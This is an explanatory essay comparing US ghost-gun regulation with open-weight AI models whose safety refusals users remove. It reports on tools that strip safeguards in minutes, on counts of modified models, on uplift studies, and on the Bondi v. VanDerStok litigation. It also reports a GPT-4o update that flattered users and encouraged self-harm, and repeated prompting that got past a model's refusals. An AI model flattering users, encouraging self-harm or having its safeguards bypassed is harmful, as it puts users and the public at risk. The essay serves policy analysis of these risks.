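# Home-made guns and open-weight AI models: how law can deal with safeguards that users remove

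## What is being compared

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and change. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is a gun made by someone without a manufacturer's licence, usually with no serial number. The two pose a similar problem for law. Gun law mostly regulates licensed businesses, and proposals for AI law would mostly regulate developers, but people make these guns and remove the refusals later, in private.

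The United States has more experience dealing with home-made guns than with open-weight AI models. Kits for finishing a gun at home spread through the 2010s, and since then states, federal regulators, courts and private litigants have tried most of the obvious remedies. How useful that experience is for AI depends on how closely the models resemble the guns.

### Home-made guns and the kit trade

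The federal Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of importing, making or dealing in firearms to hold a federal licence, keep sales records, run background checks on buyers and put serial numbers on products (Supreme Court, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). A person who makes a rifle for their own use is not in that business, and the rifle needs no serial number because only licence holders have to mark guns (Congressional Research Service, *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms*, 2022).

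*Privately Made Firearms*, a 2022 assessment by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, sets out the limits on this freedom. People whom the law bars from having guns, such as convicted felons, may not make them. Before making certain weapons, including silencers and short-barrelled rifles, a person must get ATF's approval and have the weapon entered in a federal register.

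Congress could leave this gap open for decades because few people were able to use it. In the 1980s and 1990s, home builders typically started with flat sheet metal. To turn it into a gun, they had to use presses, weld, and know where to find the other parts, with no internet to consult. The finished gun often worked less well than a factory gun. ATF describes such guns as relatively rare and says that home building had little effect on the commercial market until recently.

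This changed partly because of technology and partly because of the way the law defines a gun. Congress attached the legal duties to one part of a gun, the frame or receiver, which is the core structure that holds the firing mechanism. The manufacturer puts the serial number on that part, and selling it by itself requires a background check. When police recover a gun, ATF can use the number to trace it from the maker to the first retail buyer. None of these duties apply to barrels or triggers. So a company could sell every other part of a pistol together with a frame that still needed a little work, and ATF at the time did not consider this the sale of a firearm. The trade called these nearly finished pieces "80 percent" frames or receivers, although ATF never used a percentage to draw the line.

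ATF dates the spread of these products to 2009 on the west coast, where they were mostly receivers for AR-type rifles. A California law restricting assault weapons came in around the same time. Pistol kits followed, which packaged an unfinished frame with the remaining parts, some tooling and instructions. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported in November 2024 that many of these kits took under half an hour to assemble and required no more skill than assembling shop-bought furniture. One company, Polymer80, made more than 88 percent of the ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021 and whose origin they could identify. Other ways of making a gun at home improved over the same years. The first desktop milling machine designed for home gunmaking went on sale in 2014 for about $1,200. Designs for 3D-printed guns had drawn national attention from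 2013, though the early printed parts often failed after a few rounds.

By 2021, retailers were relying on an exemption that had served hobbyists with workshops. These sellers ran no background checks, so their customers included people who would have failed one. ATF responded with a rule that treats many kits as firearms. It took effect in August 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. The rule applies to kits and licensed dealers, but a person who makes a gun for personal use still has no federal duty to mark it.

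### Models that anyone can download

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to what a user types. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, calls a model open-weight when its weights are publicly available for download. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and customers use the model through an app or a paid connection.

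Open-weight is a narrower idea than open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but anyone who has the weights can change how it behaves without doing so.

The usual way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. The result is a modified model. A hospital might fine-tune a base model (the version its developer released) to write medical notes, or a language community might fine-tune one to handle a language the developer neglected. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter.

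Safeguards are the measures a developer builds into a model so that it refuses harmful requests or cannot help with them. Some developers train the model to decline. Some also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Companies with closed models add protection outside the model: they filter requests and answers, check who their customers are, and monitor accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can trivially disable such filters. That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, and the same kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to write medical notes can also teach it to stop refusing, often cheaply.

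Two OpenAI releases compared by Casper and colleagues show why a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, and the change reached everyone because they all used GPT-4o through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the best-known host (a site that stores models for others to download). If that model had had the same flaw, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version and urge people to switch. A host can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but copies on private machines and other sites would remain.

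Monitoring fails for a related reason. Questions put to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where staff or software can look for abuse, but a downloaded model can run without sending anything back. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers of open-weight models therefore cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The admission carries some weight because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes such models itself.

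A developer can still use licence terms to forbid any use it chooses. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used in Chinese military work anyway.

### Three ways to get one

A person who wants an untraceable gun, or a model without safeguards, can make it, finish it or get it from somebody else.

| Route | Guns | AI models |
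|---|---|---|
| Make it from raw materials | Mill or print a gun | Train a model from nothing |
| Finish a nearly complete product | Complete a kit | Fine-tune a base model |
| Obtain one that somebody else finished | Buy a trafficked ghost gun | Download a modified model from a host |

For guns, kits have mattered most. Police recovered more than 92,000 ghost guns between 2017 and 2023, and the vast majority came from kits, The Trace reported in January 2025, citing ATF data. The exact share is uncertain because ATF's later chapter, also titled *Privately Made Firearms*, sorts recoveries by type of weapon rather than by how they were made, and its total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Even so, kits appear to have mattered more than 3D printing. Researchers in Switzerland and Canada reviewed more than 180 press and police reports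 of crimes involving 3D-printed guns worldwide and found eight in which anyone had fired one. Such reports surely miss cases, and ATF says that police now encounter printed guns more often, but the gap between kits and printed guns is very wide.

Trafficking in ghost guns is largely an extension of building them at home. Between 2017 and 2021, ATF opened 316 trafficking investigations involving privately made firearms, all of which it later closed. Of the cases in which agents could identify the trafficking channel, 62.5 percent involved unlicensed making and 63.9 percent involved unlicensed dealing by private individuals, and many involved both. Nearly half of the traffickers whose role agents established were makers, so a buyer may well be dealing with the person who built the gun. Because ghost guns lack serial numbers, it is very hard to determine how many change hands before police find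 them.

Almost no one can afford to train an AI model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Modifying existing models, however, is very common. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026. Most had no usable record of what they derived from. Among those that did, the researchers counted 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 adapters, or roughly four fine-tuned models and four adapters for every base model (the categories overlap somewhat). These figures cover every kind of adaptation and do not separate out the models that lost their safeguards.

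The person who downloads a modified model has done none of this work. An unlicensed gunmaker has to make another gun for each new customer, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model does it once and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need no skill at modification if a professional team modifies the model and re-releases it for them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face has thousands of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed.

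So the finished download is probably the route that matters most for misuse of AI by ordinary people, and fine-tuning produces those downloads. This judgement is based on how supply works, not on a count of who misuses what. It holds less well for the largest models, which need substantial computing power even to run. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, although anyone with money can rent the hardware.

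The table's pairing of gun kits with base models is inexact. A kit cannot fire until somebody finishes it, which the seller expects the buyer to do, whereas a base model works from the day of its release, and a person who strips its safeguards is removing part of a complete product, generally not at the developer's invitation. Fitting a conversion device to a lawful pistol is in some ways a closer match, because a small change gives a working, legal object a capability that the law restricts. The kit comparison is still useful because in both cases a company has done the hard part and little work remains for the user.

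### Where guns and models differ

The largest difference is the cost of a copy. Every ghost gun takes parts and labour, and police who seize one have removed one gun from circulation. Model weights are a file that can be copied perfectly for almost nothing, and deleting one copy leaves the rest untouched. Halving the supply of kits should reduce the number of home-made guns, but if regulators remove half the copies of a model, anyone willing to search a little longer can still get it. Any benefit from removing copies comes from people who don't search, and there may be a lot of them.

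Models also cross borders more easily than guns do. Of the ghost-gun trafficking cases in which ATF could tell where the guns went, 68 percent involved trafficking within a single state and 13 percent involved guns leaving the country, so a national or even a state law covers much of that market. Model weights reach every country on the day of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for this reason. Casper and colleagues note that people also often alter models that others have already altered in another jurisdiction. Several of the main suppliers of base models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese, whereas a single American company made most of the identifiable kit guns.

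Supply is partly concentrated, though. Wei and colleagues found that 43.7 percent of the models in their network of recorded derivations belong to one connected cluster, and that much of the activity builds on a fairly small set of widely reused models. A rule aimed at base models would have few targets, though some might be abroad.

Lawful use is harder to compare. Gun owners have lawful purposes, and kit makers said they were serving hobbyists. But David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told The Trace that if many customers had simply enjoyed building guns, sales would not have dropped so sharply after the 2022 rule, which still lets them buy a kit once they pass a background check. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawsuits were also pushing sellers out of business at the time. Either way, a law-abiding kit buyer can get much the same thing from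 a licensed shop.

Users of open-weight models often have no such substitute. Some interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, requires the weights themselves. A clinic that must keep patient data on its own premises needs a model it can run there, and developers of closed models may never support a language with few speakers. Tse and colleagues list all of these among the benefits of openness, and add that security teams use open-weight models for defence. Restrictions on base models would affect these people along with everyone else. Intent is also less clear than it is with guns. Someone who completes a pistol kit means to make a gun, but someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

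Finally, gun laws and laws on open weights raise different constitutional questions. A court can strike down a gun law under the Second Amendment, which protects a right to keep and bear arms and has no obvious application to software. The argument for a right to publish weights would rest on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and lawyers disagree about whether a file of numbers that nobody can read counts as speech. A similar dispute has already arisen in gun law, because people also share the plans for printed guns as files online.

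## How easily safeguards come off, and who uses the result

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free software tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to answer. In further tests with Alice, a company that checks AI models for safety, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

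These tests showed that the models would answer, but not whether the answers would help anyone do harm, which is much harder to test.

Removing safeguards used to take more skill, though it was never expensive. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most protections from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for under $200. People then still had to understand how a model works inside. A newer method removes a model's ability to refuse by editing the weights directly, with no further training. Since late 2025, a tool has automated the whole job. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, says the job once took a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop. A laptop at that price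 can presumably handle only small models.

The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total. He said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, though people who download a model that someone else has modified don't need the skill.

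### How many modified models there are

Garcia, May and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). They found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

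The automated tool noticeably increased the output of modified models. People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new originals, or around 800 by early March. Weidmann's figure of 3,500 in May therefore probably includes repackaged copies and two more months of output.

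Other counts of models with safeguards removed differ mainly because researchers define the category differently. Sokhansanj found 8,608 model pages and 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, but his search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that never had a safeguard removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, including some that never had safeguards. One of those, an early release from the French company Mistral, had over 19 million downloads. Garcia and colleagues use the narrowest definition, but they used an AI model to sort the results and did not check its accuracy by hand.

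Sokhansanj's 8,608 pages made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time, and their combined downloads only slightly exceeded those of one popular small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads also don't equal users, because someone who moves to a new machine downloads the file again, while someone who copies it from a friend isn't counted.

### What a model keeps after removal

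Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent on average and the modified ones with 80 percent. Only about 3 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, which suggests that the changes did little other damage to the models. Larger models did not consistently comply more often than smaller ones.

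That experiment measured whether a model would answer, but an answer can still be wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to account for both by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by its score on a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge. If a model gets 70 percent of the test right but answers only one dangerous request in ten, its combined score is 0.07. If it answers nine in ten after somebody removes its safeguards, the combined score rises to 0.63, even though its test score is still 70 percent.

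The researchers applied this measure to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the difference between the two scores grew with size. Removing the safeguards from a small model exposes little dangerous capability. If the pattern holds for newer models, the same few minutes of work will expose more with each generation. The measure is still a proxy, because the test questions are harmless and choosing the right option is very different from carrying out an attack.

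### What runs at home, and how far behind it is

Most modified models are small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up around 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed versions can run on a phone.

The research group Epoch AI, in its series *Open-weight models*, has tracked how models that run on home computers compare with the best AI available anywhere. It estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests.

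The strongest open-weight models are too big to run on a gaming graphics card, but they trail closed models by less than smaller open-weight models do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of these larger models on hacking tasks. The better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it.

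| Estimate | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card, general ability | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
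| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap in hacking widened over the summer. On AISI's own tests, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the general lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. Even with that correction, the lag would be about eight months.

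Together, these estimates suggest that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in well under a year, and that models running on a good home machine will do so in roughly a year. AISI treats this interval as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. It also warns that the record so far is not enough to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

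The limits of home hardware are a weak barrier for anyone with a budget. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Those prices are for models as their developers serve them. Someone who wants a large modified model will usually have to rent the machines and load the weights, since few services offer one ready to use. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found a single uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which resells access to models.

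### Why almost nobody starts from nothing

Training a capable model at home would take far longer than modifying a finished one, which the Financial Times did in ten minutes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. A top gaming card might sustain 100 trillion operations a second, so one card would need about 1,500 years, even if the model fitted in its memory.

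Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in their initial training, from text containing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone training a model at home would need text on that scale as well as computing power.

Epoch AI finds that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, so the barrier is not permanent. Four more years at that rate would cut 1,500 years to little more than one. By then people could presumably download a far better model for free, so they would have little reason to train one at home. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the desktop mills and printers that gave gunmakers a practical way to avoid the kit trade.

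### What removal adds to the danger

Removing a model's refusals adds no hazardous knowledge to what the base model already had. Developers can filter such knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. So the danger that removal adds is how much more a person can do with the modified model than with a search engine or an ordinary model with imperfect safeguards.

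The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped lab to complete tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

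The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is evidence against a very large one, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

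The benefit was much larger on written and computer-based problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems of this kind. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *In silico* means done on a computer, so the participants did no laboratory work.

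Results from other trials are just as mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit, while a later one with Claude Opus 4 reported a 2.53-fold gain. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical lab work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials on novices understate how much AI helps the people most likely to succeed.

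The trials compared AI with no AI, so they don't isolate the effect of removing safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues' participants used commercial models with safeguards in place, and 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting the sensitive information they wanted. For questions of that kind, removing an open-weight model's safeguards would have added little at that time. If developers of closed models tighten their filters, modified open-weight models become the easier source.

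The trials are also going out of date. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores slightly above three of the main closed models that Zhang and colleagues' participants used. Novices can probably now download a model that gives help they could get only from closed models in 2025. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model therefore needs to know what it adds to those already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt by Reflection to find this out for its open-weight model, Beam. The trial compared how well Beam and a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no lab work.

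Hacking is a different case, because the model can do much of the work itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards also barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. Most of the hacking risk therefore comes from the base model, and removing safeguards adds rather little.

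The clearest harm so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. The output is itself illegal, so the harm doesn't depend on expert knowledge.

### Who wants a model that does not refuse

Nobody monitors downloaded models, so the evidence on how they are used comes from what people publish and sell. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a modified model. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and 16 percent were for document processing. The researchers classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could be used lawfully or unlawfully.

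In a study of commercial services and criminal forums, Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to uncensored models. The applications' uses ranged from erotic role-play to help with hacking. The study also found 32 listings related to such models across three underground forums. Michigan Public reports individual cases, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. That claim is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other findings.

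Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned that this did not prove the models were safe. That caution is fair, because models have improved a great deal since then and an attacker who used one privately might leave no sign of it.

Many people have lawful reasons for wanting these models. Security researchers need a model that will discuss attacks. Police may use one to simulate a terrorist plot, according to Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre. Other users complain that ordinary models refuse innocent requests, and some want adult fiction. Weidmann objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what an AI may say, and argues that restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models.

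Some of these needs have more to do with a model's openness than with missing safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article counters that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Nobody has compared the volume of lawful and unlawful uses, let alone their value.

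### Where the supply is concentrated

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families are each the starting point for roughly 30 percent of modified models, according to Garcia and colleagues. The Chinese share of new modified models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed near half since. The researchers attribute this to availability, since Qwen is widely used.

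No one who removes safeguards has a position comparable to the one that a single company held in pistol kits. At least 1,055 accounts have published an original modified model, and 61 percent of them published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of all the compressed copies. Downloads are also concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, the five busiest accounts served 60.6 percent of downloads and the top twenty served 85.8 percent.

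Hugging Face is the main host, but Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified there had also spread to five other platforms. Application builders often get models elsewhere. In Garcia and colleagues' sample, 43 percent of applications mentioned Ollama, a program with its own library of ready-to-run models, and only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, which suggests that use depends more on easy installation than on the number of modified models.

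The repackagers therefore seem to be the bottleneck in the supply. One of the three largest has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models, but Garcia and colleagues report that copies are still circulating.

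## Deciding which part the law controls

The people who strip safeguards from models are scattered, and the copies they make survive even if the person who made them disappears. A regulator would therefore rather act earlier, on something that every modified model depends on and only a few suppliers can make. American gun law has worked this way since 1968, attaching most of its duties to a single part of the gun. Since 2022 the courts have been arguing about how finished that part has to be before those duties apply.

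### One part stands for the whole gun

The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 counted any part of a gun as a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 replaced that with a narrower definition, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The 1968 definition covers any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, even on its own, as well as silencers and destructive devices such as bombs.

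Controlling one main part lets owners replace worn barrels and triggers freely, while still covering a part that nobody can assemble a working gun without. Congress did not say exactly what a frame or receiver was, so in 1968 ATF's predecessor defined it as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. That definition never fitted every design. AR-type rifles, for example, split these components between two pieces. The 2022 rule changed the wording so that a part could count if it housed only some of them.

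Sellers found a simpler way around the definition by leaving the part unfinished. To complete Polymer80's pistol frame, a buyer mainly had to remove some plastic tabs, which a novice could do in minutes with common tools, and drill a few holes. For decades ATF had decided such cases by comparing the unfinished frame with a finished one of the same type. It classified some unfinished frames as firearms, but it considered only the frame itself, not any drill bits or jig (a template that guides the drill) sold with it. As late as January 2021, government lawyers told a federal court that an unfinished frame did not become a firearm simply because somebody could readily convert it into one.

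### The "readily" test

The 2022 rule reversed that position. A kit now counts as a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun or if the buyer can readily turn it into one, and ATF applied the same test to unfinished frames and receivers. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists the eight factors ATF uses to decide what "readily" means: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. Scope is how much of the object has to change, and feasibility is whether the work might ruin it. ATF may also consider other factors, and it set no number of minutes or score that decides the question.

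ATF also allowed itself to consider any tools, instructions or marketing materials that the seller supplies, not just the object itself. Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the Supreme Court case reproduces two photographs from ATF's guidance to dealers. Both show an unfinished receiver with no machining in the key areas. ATF treats the one that comes with a jig and drill bits as a firearm, but not the one that comes alone.

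This stopped kit sellers from avoiding the law by leaving the frame a few steps short of finished and supplying everything needed to complete it. But the legal status of a piece of metal could now depend on what else was sold with it. The rule still does not cover raw material, and a casting, a forging or a printed body counts only once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

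### What the Supreme Court decided

Gun owners and manufacturers sued before the rule took effect. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, Texas, struck down the rule in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, largely agreed. The appeals court held that the Act didn't cover kits or unfinished frames, no matter how complete they were. In March 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

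Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, started from ordinary speech. People name manufactured things by their purpose, so they often use the name before the thing is finished. A novelist calls her unfinished manuscript a novel, and a man who brings home a box of parts from IKEA says he bought a table. Gorsuch argued that Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit was likewise already a weapon. It held every part of a pistol, its name made its purpose clear, and in an ATF test a person who had never seen the kit finished the gun in 21 minutes.

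He also found a measure of "readily" in the Act's wording. The Act says that "weapon" includes a starter gun, which fires blanks at races. Its maker blocks the barrel so that it cannot fire a bullet, but a person with no special knowledge can convert it with an ordinary power tool in less than an hour. Congress must have regarded that as ready conversion, or it would have had no reason to mention starter guns. A kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment to finish therefore also meets the test.

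Frames were a harder question, because Congress included the phrase about ready conversion in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames. Gorsuch relied on ordinary speech. He added that another section of the Act requires serial numbers on the frames of some unfinished weapons, and that ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. The challengers had told the justices that they did not object to ATF's older practice, which made it hard for them to argue that only finished frames counted.

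Thomas thought the missing phrase decided the case. Congress had expressly covered things that people could convert or assemble for weapons, silencers and destructive devices, so he took the omission for frames as deliberate. He also noted that a separate federal law restricts machine guns and defines them to include their receivers. If an object counts as whatever a user can readily turn it into, he warned, every AR-15 rifle might count as a machine gun. Gorsuch answered that the machine-gun law was worded differently and that the government had disclaimed any such reading.

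The dissenters also objected to how little the government had to prove. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the majority asked only whether it had some lawful applications. Thomas argued that if a statute covered motorcycles, a regulation that defined "motorcycle" to include any motorised vehicle would be wrong, even though some motorised vehicles are motorcycles. Justice Samuel Alito doubted that the majority had used the right standard, but agreed that the rule was consistent with the Act for products as nearly finished as Polymer80's.

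So the government won easily, but the ruling was narrow. Gorsuch compared the problem to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time until it is no longer a heap. Some kits must be too incomplete to count as weapons, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not say which. It also did not decide how much weight ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions, so the case of Thomas's two receivers remained unsettled. The Court did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

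Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried about sellers who could not tell whether the Act covered their products. He answered this worry in part by noting that the Act punishes most of these violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, however, the government generally has to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less concerned, pointing out that a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF and ask for a ruling.

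### The August 2026 decision

The Fifth Circuit (2025) sent the case back to O'Connor in May 2025. Defense Distributed (2025), a Texas company that sells unfinished frames and became known for publishing designs for printed guns, then argued that nobody, not even ATF, could say in advance what the rule covered. O'Connor at first refused to block the rule while the case continued, and by March 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) had appealed that refusal.

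The Trump administration had meanwhile spent a year reviewing the rule it inherited. In April 2026 it decided to keep the rule, according to an email shared by the lobby group Gun Owners of America and reported in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. The same month, AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported that the administration had changed its mind again. The 2022 wording was still in force that summer, and government lawyers were still defending it.

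On 17 August 2026 O'Connor held that the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished frames violated the Constitution in two ways, as Reuters reported in *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). One violation was of the Second Amendment. Since the Supreme Court decided *Bruen* in 2022, the government has had to show that a modern gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Its lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas this rule is meant to make guns traceable and keep them from people barred from having them. He added that early Americans commonly made their own guns.

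O'Connor's other ground was vagueness. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which includes fair notice of what the law forbids. Josh C, in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, quotes O'Connor's complaint that the eight factors come down to "guesswork and intuition", because ATF never specified how to weigh them or what total is enough. O'Connor found the phrase "clearly identifiable" too vague as well, since the rule gives a manufacturer no way to know at what point between a block of metal and a finished gun an object becomes a firearm.

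The judge did side with the government on three claims about how ATF made the rule. According to *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, he accepted that ATF had explained its change of position by pointing to new technology and crime data.

The order protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation (a gun-rights group) and the foundation's current and future members. It covers only four Defense Distributed products: a pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. A dealer could presumably gain the protection for those products by joining the foundation. Everyone else remains subject to the rule (The Signal, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*, 2026). The order also leaves state laws on kits in place (Schwaar, *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer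 Gun Blocking Law*, 2026).

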